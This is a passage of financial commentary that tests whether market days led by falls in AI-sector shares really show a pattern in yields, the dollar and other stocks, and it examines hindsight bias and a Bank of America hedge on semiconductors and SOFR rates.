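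Such days are easy to find after the fact. Suppose that AI shares, yields, the dollar and other shares each rise or fall at random. AI shares would then fall while the other three followed the rehearsal pattern on one day in 16. There were 41 trading days from 8 October to 4 December, so chance alone would produce two or three perfect examples, which could look like a convincing pattern to anyone who ignored the other days.

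The label "AI-led" is also partly a judgment after the fact, because reporters explain a day's trading once they know how it ended. They wrote about a flight to safety on 20 November, when yields fell, and about oil on 12 November, when yields rose. Dropping 12 November from the sample as an oil day would therefore exclude a failure because of its outcome. Adding it to the table would give bonds six successes in ten.

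A fair test would fix the rule before looking at the results, for example by counting every day on which the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index loses at least 3% and using only closing prices. Bank of America's October hedge comes close, because its terms were set in advance. It pays only if technology shares fall far enough and the 10-year SOFR rate is 25 basis points lower than forward contracts implied. Technology shares had fallen far enough by 20 November, but the 10-year Treasury yield was at most 18 basis points below its 16 October level. By 4 December it was only seven basis points below. If SOFR rates moved in step with Treasury yields, an investor who bought the hedge on 16 October would have collected nothing had it expired on either date instead of in September 2027.
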